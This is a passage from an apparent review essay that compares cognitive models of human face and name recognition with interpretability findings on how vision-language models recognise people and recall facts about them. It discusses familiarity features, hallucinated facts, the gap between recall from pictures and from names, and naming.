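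Covert recognition does not prove that identity nodes exist. In *Simulating face recognition*, Young and Burton (1999) compare their network with a rival by Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, which spreads its knowledge across many units and also reproduces covert recognition. Young and Burton prefer their own model because the rival could simulate only the findings it was designed for. VLMs also spread much of their information across many units, so a weak trace of recognition in a VLM would be compatible with either model.

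### Capgras syndrome

Some researchers regard Capgras syndrome as the mirror image of prosopagnosia. People with this delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone they know well, often a spouse. In this theory, patients recognise the face but lack the emotional response that normally accompanies it, and they explain its absence by concluding that the person is an impostor. A handful of case studies support the theory by showing reduced skin conductance responses to familiar faces. Some psychologists think patients must also have a deficit in evaluating beliefs, which explains why they keep the delusion despite evidence such as an engraved wedding ring.

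Fiacconi, Barkley and colleagues (2014), in *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*, question the comparison with prosopagnosia. Their patient, a 79-year-old man with Lewy body dementia, repeatedly believed that his wife was an impostor. He also had difficulty recognising famous people from their faces and voices, though not from their names. A second patient with the same dementia but no delusion did not have these difficulties. This suggests that Capgras syndrome can impair recognition itself, although only one patient had the delusion.

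If the mirror-image theory is right, the stage models are incomplete, because they have no separate route for an emotional response to a known face. A VLM could similarly have a familiarity signal separate from its representation of who someone is. If researchers found such a signal, they could suppress it and check whether the model still identifies the person.

### Known-entity features in language models

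Language models have a signal of this kind for names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find it in Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or sentiment.

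Ferrando and colleagues first asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct facts and as unknown if all its answers were wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then recorded the active features at the last token of each name. The score of feature $j$ for known entities was

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

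where $f$ is the share of entities in each group that activate the feature. For example, a feature that is active for 90% of known songs and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85 for songs. Ferrando and colleagues calculated the score separately for each type of entity and chose the feature with the highest minimum, so that a feature specific to songs would not qualify. They chose an unknown-entity feature in the same way.

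The most general features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A single signal for many entities resembles the common threshold in the network theory. However, the autoencoder sets weak activations to zero, so a signal that grows gradually inside the model could appear to turn on abruptly.

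Ferrando and colleagues tested what the features do by steering the model, or adding a feature's direction to its internal state. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the unknown-entity direction.

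Steering with random features was the control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as large as the state they modified, so the signal's normal variation may have less influence than these results suggest.

The signal also affects recall. The attention heads that move facts from the name to the last position paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even when the name was known. In the psychologists' network, by contrast, crossing the familiarity threshold doesn't change how much activation reaches the facts. Gemma 2 is closer to the 1986 model in this respect, because a positive match seems to give better access to facts.

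This experiment cannot show that familiarity is separate from factual knowledge, because Ferrando and colleagues used the model's factual answers to classify entities as known or unknown. The enrichment account can explain the same result if the feature measures how many facts the model has gathered about a name. A stricter test would use names that appear often in the training data but about which the model can recall no facts.

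### How false familiarity leads to invented facts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). They replaced the model's MLPs with a more interpretable approximation and traced how its features influenced one another. Features that lead the model to decline appear to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities and known answers suppress them. This suppression allows the model to answer "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" does not suppress the default, so the model apologises and does not name a sport.

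When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. The model can make the same error without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study.

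Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising Karpathy's name was enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model lacked the answer. Once it began to answer, a well-known paper from his field was a plausible continuation. The Karpathy case supports the third prediction better than Ferrando and colleagues' results do, because the familiarity signal was present without the fact the user wanted. But the model evidently had information about his field, so the case does not show familiarity on its own.

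The explanation is also incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

Identity features seem to affect answers differently from general familiarity features. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that strengthening features specific to Jordan in a prompt about Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. In Claude, the general features had produced a sport with no clear connection to anyone. We would expect this difference if familiarity and identity were separate, though the comparison involves two different models.

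When people falsely recognise someone, by contrast, they usually have a specific wrong person in mind. A diarist who mistook a stranger for an acquaintance would normally have recalled facts that were true of that acquaintance. Itoh and colleagues explain such mistakes as a competition in which the first identity node to reach the threshold determines who is recognised. Their participants tended to mistake close acquaintances for one another, and likewise people they hardly knew.

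With Karpathy, by contrast, Claude identified the right person but gave a false fact. The closest cases in the diary study are those in which someone seemed familiar and nothing more came to mind, but the diarists noticed that they could recall nothing more. The stage models describe how people retrieve facts but include no step for deciding whether to answer, so they cannot explain why a language model invents a fact when a person would usually admit to not remembering.

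### Familiarity signals for photographs

The closest evidence for images comes from *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026), which tested four VLMs on questions from POPVQA and on questions about plants and animals. A model would pass the recognition test for a photograph of Williams if it answered yes when asked whether the picture showed him, and no when asked about three other people. Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's internal state whether it had recognised the entity. The state at the last image token was the most informative.

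The three extra questions matter because VLMs often answer yes regardless of what the picture shows. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the entity being asked about with a different one, so that the correct answer was always no. Gemma-3-12B still answered yes in 50% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 34%, and both were among the models Vo and colleagues tested. If a model guesses yes with probability $q$ on each of the four questions independently, its chance of passing is $q(1-q)^3$, which never exceeds about 11%. But a model could still pass without identifying Williams if the other three people clearly differed from him in age or sex.

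The probes may have detected something other than familiarity. Because VLMs identify the logos in POPVQA much more often than the celebrities, a probe that only distinguished logos from faces would have some success. The failures used to train the probes also seem to include pictures that Vo and colleagues degraded until the model no longer recognised the entity, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting poor image quality. Using only clear photographs of faces would avoid both problems.

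No published study appears to have tested whether a known face activates the same familiarity feature as a known name. Castro-Laguardia, Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues (2023) used a suitable neuroscience method in *Familiarity Processing through Faces and Names*. They scanned the brains of 32 participants, who saw the faces and names of their parents, partner and best friend, mixed with those of another participant's loved ones. The researchers trained a classifier on the scans to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar faces and tested it on names, then did the reverse.

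In parts of the frontal lobes and several other regions, the classifier distinguished familiar from unfamiliar people across faces and names. In other areas, including part of the right fusiform gyrus, it did so only for faces. The human brain may therefore have both a common familiarity signal and one specific to faces. The common signal could also reflect emotion, since all the familiar people were loved ones. Yet when trained and tested only on names, the classifier did not reliably distinguish familiar from unfamiliar ones in any area, which the researchers attribute to weaker brain responses to names.

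Researchers could apply the method to a VLM by training a probe on known and unknown faces at each layer and testing it on names, then training on names and testing on faces. Success in both directions would suggest the common signal that the network theory predicts. To show that the model uses this signal, they could find its direction from names alone and add it while the model processes a photograph of a stranger. If the model became more likely to give facts about the stranger, the signal would affect recall from faces as well as names.

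Castro-Laguardia and colleagues' use of other participants' loved ones as unfamiliar faces is also worth copying. The same face was familiar to one participant and unfamiliar to another, so familiarity did not depend on how the photographs looked. For a VLM, researchers could train two copies of a model on different halves of a set of invented people, much as Ko and colleagues taught a model invented profiles. A probe could not then succeed just because celebrity photographs tend to have better lighting. If some of the invented people had only a face and a name, the experiment would also test whether a model can recognise someone as familiar without having learned any other facts about them.

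### When a model declines to name someone

A VLM that doesn't name Williams may have failed to recognise him, or it may have recognised him but been trained not to name him. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, released in 2023, to refuse requests to identify people in photographs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude has listed a similar restriction. Such policies protect people's privacy and don't apply to logos or landmarks, so a VLM can name people less often than other entities even if it recognises both equally well.

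This matters for any study that treats a missing name as a failure to recognise someone. Cohen and colleagues, for example, kept only the entities the model had named. If a model recognises some celebrities but declines to name them, its measured recognition rate will be too low, and the remaining sample will consist of people for whom the refusal training did not work. Refusals might explain part of the low identification rates for celebrities in POPVQA, but we can't tell how much from the rates alone.

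A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because VLMs rarely abstain. *Seeing without Looking* gave seven models the option to answer "unknown". Even without an image, six chose it in at most 1% of cases, and the seventh in 11%.

Some evidence suggests that a model could decline to answer while its familiarity signal remains strong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals of dangerous requests depend on features for harmful requests, whereas its apologies about unknown names depend on the default features described above. Another forum post, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline. Both findings come from text, so a trained refusal to name people in photographs could work differently.

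Research on covert recognition suggests several ways to distinguish the two cases. Patients learned correct pairs of faces and names faster than incorrect ones, so a researcher could train a VLM on both kinds of pair and compare how quickly it learns them. Herschel's results suggest showing the model several photographs of the same person at once. The table gives the results expected for a simple case of each kind.

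| Test | Model does not recognise Williams | Model recognises him but declines |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of his name and the names of similar actors | No preference for his name | Preference for his name |
| Train on correct and incorrect face-name pairs | Learns both equally fast | Learns correct pairs faster |
| Show several photographs of him together | May begin to name him if the signal was only weak | Still declines |
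| Test the same model before refusal training | Does not name him | Names him |
| Suppress the features that cause refusals | Gives a wrong name or none | Gives his name |

The comparison actors should resemble Williams in age, sex and general appearance, since otherwise a model could prefer his name without recognising him individually. Each test also needs photographs of people the model cannot know. If suppressing refusals also makes the model confidently name these people, the intervention is causing it to guess, and a correct name for Williams is weaker evidence that the model had already recognised him.

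Refusal training may also weaken the connection between Williams's face and his identity. The model could then resemble PH, with traces of recognition in indirect tests but too weak a signal to name him. Comparing the model's familiarity signal before and after the training would show whether it had lost some of its ability to recognise him or had only learned not to name him.

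## From an identity to facts

The fourth prediction is that once a model has identified a person, it can recall the same facts whether it was given a face or a name. A VLM that has recognised Robin Williams in a photograph should answer as many questions about him as when it is given his name. Many VLMs fall short of this, but so do people, and we can use the human results to judge how strictly to apply the prediction.

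### What people recall from faces and voices

Most of the human experiments compare faces with voices. In the stage models both cues lead to the same identity node, so once people find someone familiar, they should recall as much from a voice as from a face. Hanley, Smith and Hadfield (1998) tested this in *I Recognise You but I Can't Place You* by playing television interviews with 40 celebrities to 60 students. Half of the students watched with the sound off, and the other half heard the interviews without seeing them. Those who saw the faces found an average of 37.4 celebrities familiar and recalled the occupation of 92% of them. Those who heard the voices found 28.1 familiar and recalled the occupation of 63%.

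Hanley and colleagues point out that a fault between the identity node and the facts could not produce this difference, because faces and voices share that connection. They suggest that the link to the identity node is weaker for voices than for faces. They also found that when students recognized a face as familiar but could recall nothing else, hearing the voice helped them more than seeing the face again. This fits the idea that the voice adds activation to the same node through a second route.

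The students who heard voices also called more strangers familiar, so they may have guessed more often. Later researchers therefore blurred the faces until people recognised them about as rarely as the voices. The first such experiment found no advantage for faces. However, *Person Recognition Is Easier from Faces than from Voices* (Barsics, 2014) reports that people could guess the right occupation for 40% of that experiment's voice recordings. The advantage returned when researchers used more neutral recordings.

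Celebrities are still a poor choice for this comparison, because the media show their faces more often than they play their voices. Brédart, Barsics and Hanley (2009), in *Recalling semantic information about personally known faces and voices*, therefore tested 54 students on 16 of their own teachers and 16 strangers. Everyone in the recordings wore the same black gown and read out the same article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The students had to recall whether the person was a professor or an assistant and which subject that person taught.

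| | Clear faces | Blurred faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers found familiar | 93% | 65% | 59% |
| Strangers found familiar | 5% | 17% | 24% |
| Familiar teachers about whom students recalled the facts | 96% | 77% | 47% |

The numbers of blurred faces and voices that students found familiar did not differ significantly, but students were still better at telling teachers from strangers by their blurred faces. If students called unrecognised teachers familiar as often as they did strangers, they would have truly recognised roughly 58% of the teachers' blurred faces and 46% of their voices, and recalled the facts for about 88% and 65% of these. Guessing would then explain some of the difference in recall, but not most of it. Barsics and Brédart (2012), in *Recalling semantic information about newly learned faces and voices*, found the same advantage for faces with people participants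 had only just learned about, which rules out unequal past exposure as the explanation.

Brédart and colleagues see their result as a problem for the network version of the stage theory. If familiarity arises at the identity node, a face and a voice that seem equally familiar should give equal access to the facts. The 1986 model avoids this problem because it places familiarity earlier. Barsics argues that either model can fit the result if voices have weaker links, since a voice might activate the node enough for familiarity but not enough to retrieve facts. Hanley (2014) reviews this research in *Accessing stored knowledge of familiar people from faces names and voices* and concludes that each kind of cue can signal familiarity by itself. He finds no convincing evidence that people store separate sets of facts for each cue.

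If there is a single store of facts about people, a face and a voice should bring back largely the same facts whenever both give a strong signal. *Item consistency in retrieving person-specific semantic information from faces and voices* (Piccininni, Gainotti and colleagues, 2017) examined this in 155 Italians, who answered three questions about each of 40 celebrities. Agreement between face and voice answers ranged from 46% for the singer Patty Pravo to 94% for the actor Roberto Benigni. It was about 94% when participants had recognised both the face and the voice without hesitation, and about 45% when they had hesitated over both. The scoring was generous, because one shared detail counted as complete agreement on the third question. Even so, the pattern looks more like weak access to a common store than like two stores with different contents.

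Studies of VLMs compare pictures with names, a comparison for which there is less evidence from humans. *Elements of person knowledge* compares its results for famous faces with those of an earlier study of famous names. Both studies found the same electrical brain response, which suggests that people retrieve facts in the same way from a face or a name, but does not show that they retrieve as many facts from each.

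An accuracy gap between pictures and names is therefore not enough to reject the stage models, because a VLM's picture route could be weak, as the human voice route seems to be. If so, a stronger signal should let the model recall the missing facts.

### Fourteen models compared

In late 2025, Venhoff and colleagues measured the gap in 14 VLMs. They took pictures from Wikipedia and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write questions about their subjects, such as who invented the thing shown. They kept a question only if the VLM could name the subject, and collected 1,000 questions per model this way. They compared the VLM's answer from the picture with the answer to a text-only version that gave the subject's name. For an adapter model, the text-only answer came from the language model its developers had built it on. Native models have no such predecessor. The table shows the percentage of correct answers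 and the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Design | From name | From picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41 | 23 | −18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Adapter | 41 | 24 | −17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44 | 28 | −16 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68 | 56 | −12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30 | 19 | −11 |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41 | 36 | −5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36 | 31 | −5 |
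| Llama-4-Maverick | Native | 75 | 71 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77 | 73 | −4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Native | 66 | 63 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30 | 28 | −2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49 | 53 | +4 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse from pictures, although chance could account for a difference of two or three points. Model size does not explain the losses, since Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, lost 12 points and Gemma-3-12B lost none. Venhoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-VL does well for an adapter model because it was trained on images and text for unusually long.

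The figures for adapter models may partly reflect forgetting. Training on images also changed the language model inside LLaVA, which may have lost some facts. It would then do worse with a written name too. Cohen and colleagues gave the same VLM both versions of each question and still found a gap, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. Venhoff and colleagues also used pictures of landscapes, buildings and banknotes, and did not report separate results for people.

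### Which layers take part

To find the source of the gap, Venhoff and colleagues applied attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, to five of the models: three LLaVA models with large losses, and Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or none. For 100 correctly answered questions per model, they added random noise to the name or the image tokens and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved from the original ones. They then estimated how much restoring each MLP or attention component's original output would reverse this change.

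Activation patching would need a separate run for every component. Attribution patching instead uses gradients, which give the effect of a very small change in each number of a component's output and which a single backward pass can supply for the whole network. The score of a component at position $t$ is

$$a(t) = \left|\sum_d G_d(t)\left(H_d^{\text{clean}}(t) - H_d^{\text{corrupted}}(t)\right)\right|$$

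where $H_d$ is the $d$-th number in the component's output and $G_d$ is its gradient. Suppose the output has only two numbers, which restoration would change by 0.5 and −0.2, and their gradients are −2 and 1. The sum is −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2, so restoring this component should reduce the disturbance by about 1.2, and its score is 1.2. The score ignores the sign, which means that a component whose restoration would make matters worse can score just as highly.

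In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pictures activated the same two sites that written names activate in language models. In the LLaVA models, pictures activated only the site at the last position. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pictures bypass the early MLPs that LLaVA's language model uses to retrieve facts from names.

Ko and colleagues, however, found that MLPs at the image tokens did contribute in LLaVA-1.5-7B, mainly in layers 7 to 12. They swapped photographs instead of adding noise, and they trained the model on the people in question. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Both studies suggest that the first few layers, where names have their largest effect, contribute little when LLaVA is given a picture instead.

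The probes showed a similar contrast between models. Venhoff and colleagues used 2,500 pictures from the 50 ImageNet categories and trained each layer's probe on a fifth of them, about ten per category. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high throughout.

ImageNet categories are kinds of things, and telling a teapot from a lobster is much easier than telling Williams from another bearded actor. The probes also read the average state at the question tokens, not the image tokens, so they show when information about the picture reaches the question. This may be long after the model has identified the subject.

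### Supplying the missing activity

Venhoff and colleagues next tried to repair the LLaVA models. For each one, they selected 100 questions that the original language model had answered correctly and the VLM had not. They saved the output of the language model's early MLPs at the name tokens and inserted it into the VLM's run on the picture. Since the VLM's input had no name tokens, they used gradients to find the position where the inserted output was most likely to make the VLM give the language model's answer.

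This recovered 35% of the lost answers on average. Inserting the same output at random positions recovered 16%. Back-patching, which Nikankin and colleagues had also tried, recovered 13% by copying the VLM's own image states from later layers into earlier ones.

The 35% probably overstates the benefit. Venhoff and colleagues report the best range of layers for each model. They also chose the position using the language model's answer, which was correct for all 100 questions, while random insertion did not use that answer.

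The inserted output may also have contained the answer. In Geva and colleagues' account, early MLPs add facts at the position of the name, so the language model's output at "Robin Williams" might already include information about Marsha Garces. The VLM would then only have to read out the fact without retrieving it. The experiment shows that the LLaVA models lack something their language models produce at a name, but it does not show that late identification is the reason.

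### A larger gap for objects, food, landmarks and digits

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a larger gap with a stricter selection of questions. They tested seven VLMs, including GPT-4V and several versions of LLaVA, on pictures of everyday objects, food, landmarks and handwritten digits. A question about Stonehenge, for example, counted only if the model met three conditions:

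- It named Stonehenge correctly from the picture.
- It answered correctly when it had both the picture and the name.
- It failed when the question left out the name and the picture was uninformative, such as random pixels.

The models answered 84.70% of the remaining questions correctly when given the name and an uninformative picture, but only 42.05% when given the real picture and no name. Accuracy fell by more than half in every model.

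The way the questions were selected somewhat exaggerates this gap. Ashok and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when given the name, but did not require it to have succeeded from the picture alone. Lucky guesses and easily recalled names therefore favour the text condition. None of the subjects were people, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about questions concerning Williams.

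The digits are the most informative case because addition requires no facts about an entity. Models answered sums such as "5 + 17" correctly 98.66% of the time. When the question was "the digit in the image + 17", accuracy fell to 31.28%, although the models had named the same digits correctly. The models thus seem to have general difficulty using what they identify in an image as the input to a further step, and recall from photographs may be one example.

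Ashok and colleagues also examined the internal states of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. They made the questions multiple choice and tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer across its layers. This probability began to rise at earlier layers when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. That fits the late-identification account, but the probability may also rise later for any answer with little evidence behind it.

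They then compared the model's internal state when given only the picture with its state when also given the name. The two states were more alike for questions the model answered correctly. Ashok and colleagues suggest that recall fails when the internal state contains too little information about the entity or too weak a signal. Psychologists explain poor recall from voices in a similar way.

A probe at layer 20 predicted these failures with 92.6% to 99.3% accuracy, depending on the image collection, compared with 52.8% to 81.5% for always predicting the more common outcome. But when Ashok and colleagues trained a probe on objects, food and landmarks and applied it to OKVQA, a general set of questions about pictures, its accuracy was only 64.3%, compared with 60.2% for a method based on the model's confidence in its answer. Much of what the probe learned evidently applied only to the kinds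 of question in its training data.

### Whether late identification causes the gap

Venhoff and colleagues think the gap arises because LLaVA identifies the subject only after the layers that recall facts about it. Cohen and colleagues had suspected a similar cause, but in their data the gap was no smaller for entities that the model identified early.

The two studies control for different things. Venhoff and colleagues' case depends on comparing five models. The three in which information arrived late had the large losses, but they also differed from the other two in their encoders, language models and amount of training. More training could improve identification and recall independently. Cohen and colleagues compared entities within one model at a time, which removes these differences. But their early and late entities may have differed in kind, with more logos in one group and more people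 in the other. Comparing each group's accuracy from pictures with its accuracy from names only partly corrects for this.

"Early" also refers to different positions in the decoder in the two studies. Cohen and colleagues' freezing experiment measured what was available at the image positions, whereas Venhoff and colleagues' probes measured what had reached the question. Williams's identity could be available at the image positions in layer 3 but not reach the question until layer 15 or later. The freezing result therefore counts against slow recognition at the image positions as the main cause of the gap, but not against slow transfer to the question.

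Slow transfer does not fully explain the failure either. If Williams's identity were available at the image positions in layer 3, the MLPs could add facts about him there, as they do at a written name, and attention could retrieve the answer later. LLaVA often fails to produce these facts, so the early MLPs probably do not respond to the identity in the form it takes when it comes from a picture.

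Venhoff and colleagues found independent evidence of such a mismatch in LLaVA. The average cosine similarity between its image tokens and its language model's input vectors for words was between 0.06 and 0.08, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens instead resemble the language model's middle-layer representations of text. If so, the early MLPs could fail to detect an identity no matter how early it became available.

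Venhoff and colleagues think the mismatch partly explains why identification comes late. But it could reduce recall even when identification is early, which would explain why Cohen and colleagues found no advantage for entities identified early. Of the explanations considered here, this one best fits both studies. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B may avoid the problem because longer training on images allowed their early layers to adapt to image tokens.

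Back-patching was not a good test of this view, although its weak effect seems to support it, since moving a state to an earlier layer doesn't change its form. The copied states probably didn't give the earliest MLPs a complete identity. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE, Venhoff and colleagues copied states from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11. If each state moved five layers down, layers 1 to 5 received states from layers 6 to 10, where the model may not yet have finished identifying the subject. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they copied states into no layer below 13.

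A better experiment would separate form from timing. A researcher could use many known people to train a simple converter that turns LLaVA's state for a person's photograph into its state for the person's name. They could then insert Williams's state into an early layer with and without conversion. If form is the problem, only the converted state should improve recall. Inserting the converted state at later and later layers would show whether timing also matters.

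It is also unclear whether the picture route is just weak or leads to different facts. In the network example, halving the input from Williams's face lowered "actor" only from 0.25 to 0.23, but a network that could report only facts above 0.24 would then fail to report his occupation. A slightly weaker signal could therefore cause a large loss of facts. In that case the least accessible facts should be lost first, whereas separate circuits need not produce that order.

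None of these studies reports which facts disappear. A researcher could rank many facts about Williams by how likely a VLM is to give each one when it reads his name, and again when it sees his photograph. Similar rankings would suggest a weak route to a common store. This test would parallel Piccininni and colleagues' comparison of answers from faces and voices.

### Why reasoning aloud helps

A VLM can avoid much of the difficulty by writing the name of the person in the picture before it answers. Once it has written "Robin Williams", the name becomes part of its input, and the early MLPs receive it just as if the user had typed it.

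Venhoff and colleagues tested this by asking the VLMs to describe the picture, identify its subject, summarise what they knew about the subject and only then answer. The text-only models also had to reason before answering, to control for the general benefit of reasoning. The table gives the remaining gap between name and picture, in percentage points, for some of the models. A negative number means the VLM did better from the picture.

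| Model | Gap when answering directly | Gap when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 18 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 16 | 8 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 12 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11 | 17 |
| Pixtral-12B | 5 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 | −8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | −5 |

For most models, reasoning helped more with pictures than with names. Pixtral-Large's accuracy rose from 56% to 71% with pictures, but only from 68% to 72% with names. This supports the idea that the picture route, rather than a lack of stored facts, was limiting its answers. It doesn't show whether the identity otherwise arrives too late or in the wrong form, because writing the name supplies it both early and in the right form.

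LLaVA-MORE and LLaVA-1.5-7B are exceptions. LLaVA-MORE gained five points on both kinds of question, so its gap stayed at 18 points. It had previously named every subject correctly, but it may not have repeated the right name while reasoning, or it may have lost facts that its original language model could still recall. Giving the VLM the written name and the same instructions would distinguish these possibilities. LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse with reasoning, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured responses.

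The effect resembles Hanley and colleagues' finding that a voice can help someone who finds a face familiar but cannot recall who it is. In both cases, a second cue reaches the same knowledge by another route. However, the VLM produces its second cue, the name, itself. A person could not do this in the 1986 model, because the name becomes available only after the facts.

Ashok and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on this remedy. Each answer takes more computation when the model writes more text. A model may also describe a crowded picture without mentioning the person the user is asking about. And models tend to give text more weight than images when the two conflict, so if a VLM wrote the wrong name, it might not use the photograph to correct it. Developers usually train an adapter model's projector on captions. As an alternative to the remedy, Ashok and colleagues propose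 adding factual questions about what the pictures show, so that the projector learns to produce image tokens that lead to stored facts, but they did not test this.

### Adapter and native models

The strict form of the prediction fails for adapter models with limited training on images, such as LLaVA. These models can name a subject from a picture and still miss facts that they recall when given the name in text. Under the stage models, a weak link between picture and identity could explain this, but a mismatch in form fits the evidence at least as well, and separate circuits remain possible. Qwen2.5-VL is also an adapter model, but it does not have a large gap between recall from pictures and recall from names.

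The native models come much closer to the prediction, losing zero to four points. But equal accuracy does not require a shared identity node. Nikankin and colleagues found largely separate circuits for names and pictures in Gemma 3, so two such circuits can apparently be about equally accurate.

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. In the newer models that Min and colleagues studied, recalling facts was a smaller problem than identifying the person. But those models write out their reasoning, often including the person's name, before they answer, so their results do not show how well they can recall facts from a picture without the written name.

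The prediction may be less accurate for questions about people than these averages suggest. In Cohen and colleagues' data, Qwen2-VL had a much larger gap for celebrities than overall. Gemma 3 could have no gap on average and still answer fewer questions about Williams from his photograph than from his name.

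## Names, facts and the direction of the links

The fifth prediction is that a VLM can recall facts about Robin Williams without using his name, that it retrieves those facts before the name, and that the links between his face, his name and the facts work in both directions. The first two claims come from the common human experience of recognising an actor and remembering several of his films but not his name.

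### Why people forget names

People find a name harder to recall than an occupation, even when the two are the same word. In 1987, McWeeny and colleagues showed participants unfamiliar faces and gave each face a surname and an occupation. Some words could be either, so half of the participants learned that a man was called Mr Baker and the other half learned that he was a baker. Participants recalled the word better when it was an occupation. In the 2017 review *The cognitive psychology and neuroscience of naming people*, Brédart considers this probably the strongest evidence that names are harder to recall than ordinary nouns, since the sound and frequency of the word can't explain the difference. Age also affects names more than facts. In one experiment with equally familiar celebrities, older participants more often had a name on the tip of their tongue than younger ones but recalled professions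 just as well.

Brain damage can impair people's ability to name others without impairing their knowledge about them. Brédart describes a patient, JFJ, who had normal language and knowledge about people but great difficulty naming them. In another study, 11 patients with damage to the left temporal pole, the front end of the temporal lobe, named 58.1% of the famous people they recognised, compared with 89.8% for patients with damage on the right side and 85.0% for healthy participants. Patients with damage on the left also had trouble naming people whose voices they recognised, so the problem isn't limited to faces.

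Volfart and colleagues know of no patient with the reverse pattern, who could name faces but had lost access to facts about the people. The 1986 model, which has no direct path from a face to a name, predicts that no such patient exists. However, *Naming very familiar people* (Brédart, Brennen and colleagues, 2005) cites two case reports that seem to describe such patients: *Naming faces and objects without comprehension* and *Naming people ignoring semantics in a patient with left frontal damage*.

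In the 1986 model, names are hard to recall because they come last in the sequence. *I recognize your face but I can't remember your name* (Burton and Bruce, 1992) showed that the network version can explain the difficulty without a separate store for names. Most names belong to only one person the observer knows, whereas many people share an occupation. When Williams's identity node activates "actor", that unit can activate other actors' nodes, which send activation back to it, but his name gets no such support. On this account, the name and the facts start to become active at the same time, but the name becomes active more slowly. *Brain-Potential Evidence for the Time Course of Access to Biographical Facts* (Abdel Rahman, Sommer and Schweinberger, 2002) sets out this contrast between sequential and parallel access.

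Suppose the small network from the worked example also has a unit for the name "Robin Williams", in the same pool as "actor" and linked only to his identity node. With the original settings, Tom Hanks's node stays below zero and sends nothing back to "actor", so the name and the occupation both settle at about 0.18. If identity nodes no longer inhibit one another, Hanks's node becomes active and supports "actor", which rises to about 0.28, while the name drops to 0.14. Uniqueness therefore makes a name harder to retrieve than a shared fact only if the nodes of other people who share that fact become active enough to support it.

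Other explanations don't depend on either model. A name gives almost no information about the person, and Brédart reports that people have less trouble naming cartoon characters whose names describe them, such as Grumpy. Naming a person also requires one specific label, whereas an object often has several acceptable names. When participants could give either the actor's or the character's name, as with Harrison Ford playing Indiana Jones, they got stuck less often than with actors whose characters' names they didn't know.

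### When the name comes first

People usually recall facts about a person before the name, but the order can reverse for people they see every day. Brédart and colleagues (2005) found that participants named their colleagues' faces faster than they classified those colleagues by highest degree. The same held for nationality in a second experiment. *Children and adults recall the names of highly familiar faces faster* extends the result to highly familiar famous faces. These findings count against a strict sequence in which facts must always come first. They fit a network in which names and facts become active in parallel and frequent use strengthens the links to a name.

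If frequency of use determines the order, a VLM should produce names easily. VLMs learn about faces largely from captioned pictures, and a caption under a photograph of Williams is presumably more likely to state his name than his nationality or his spouse. For an adapter model, captions may be the only training data that connects his face to anything specific about him.

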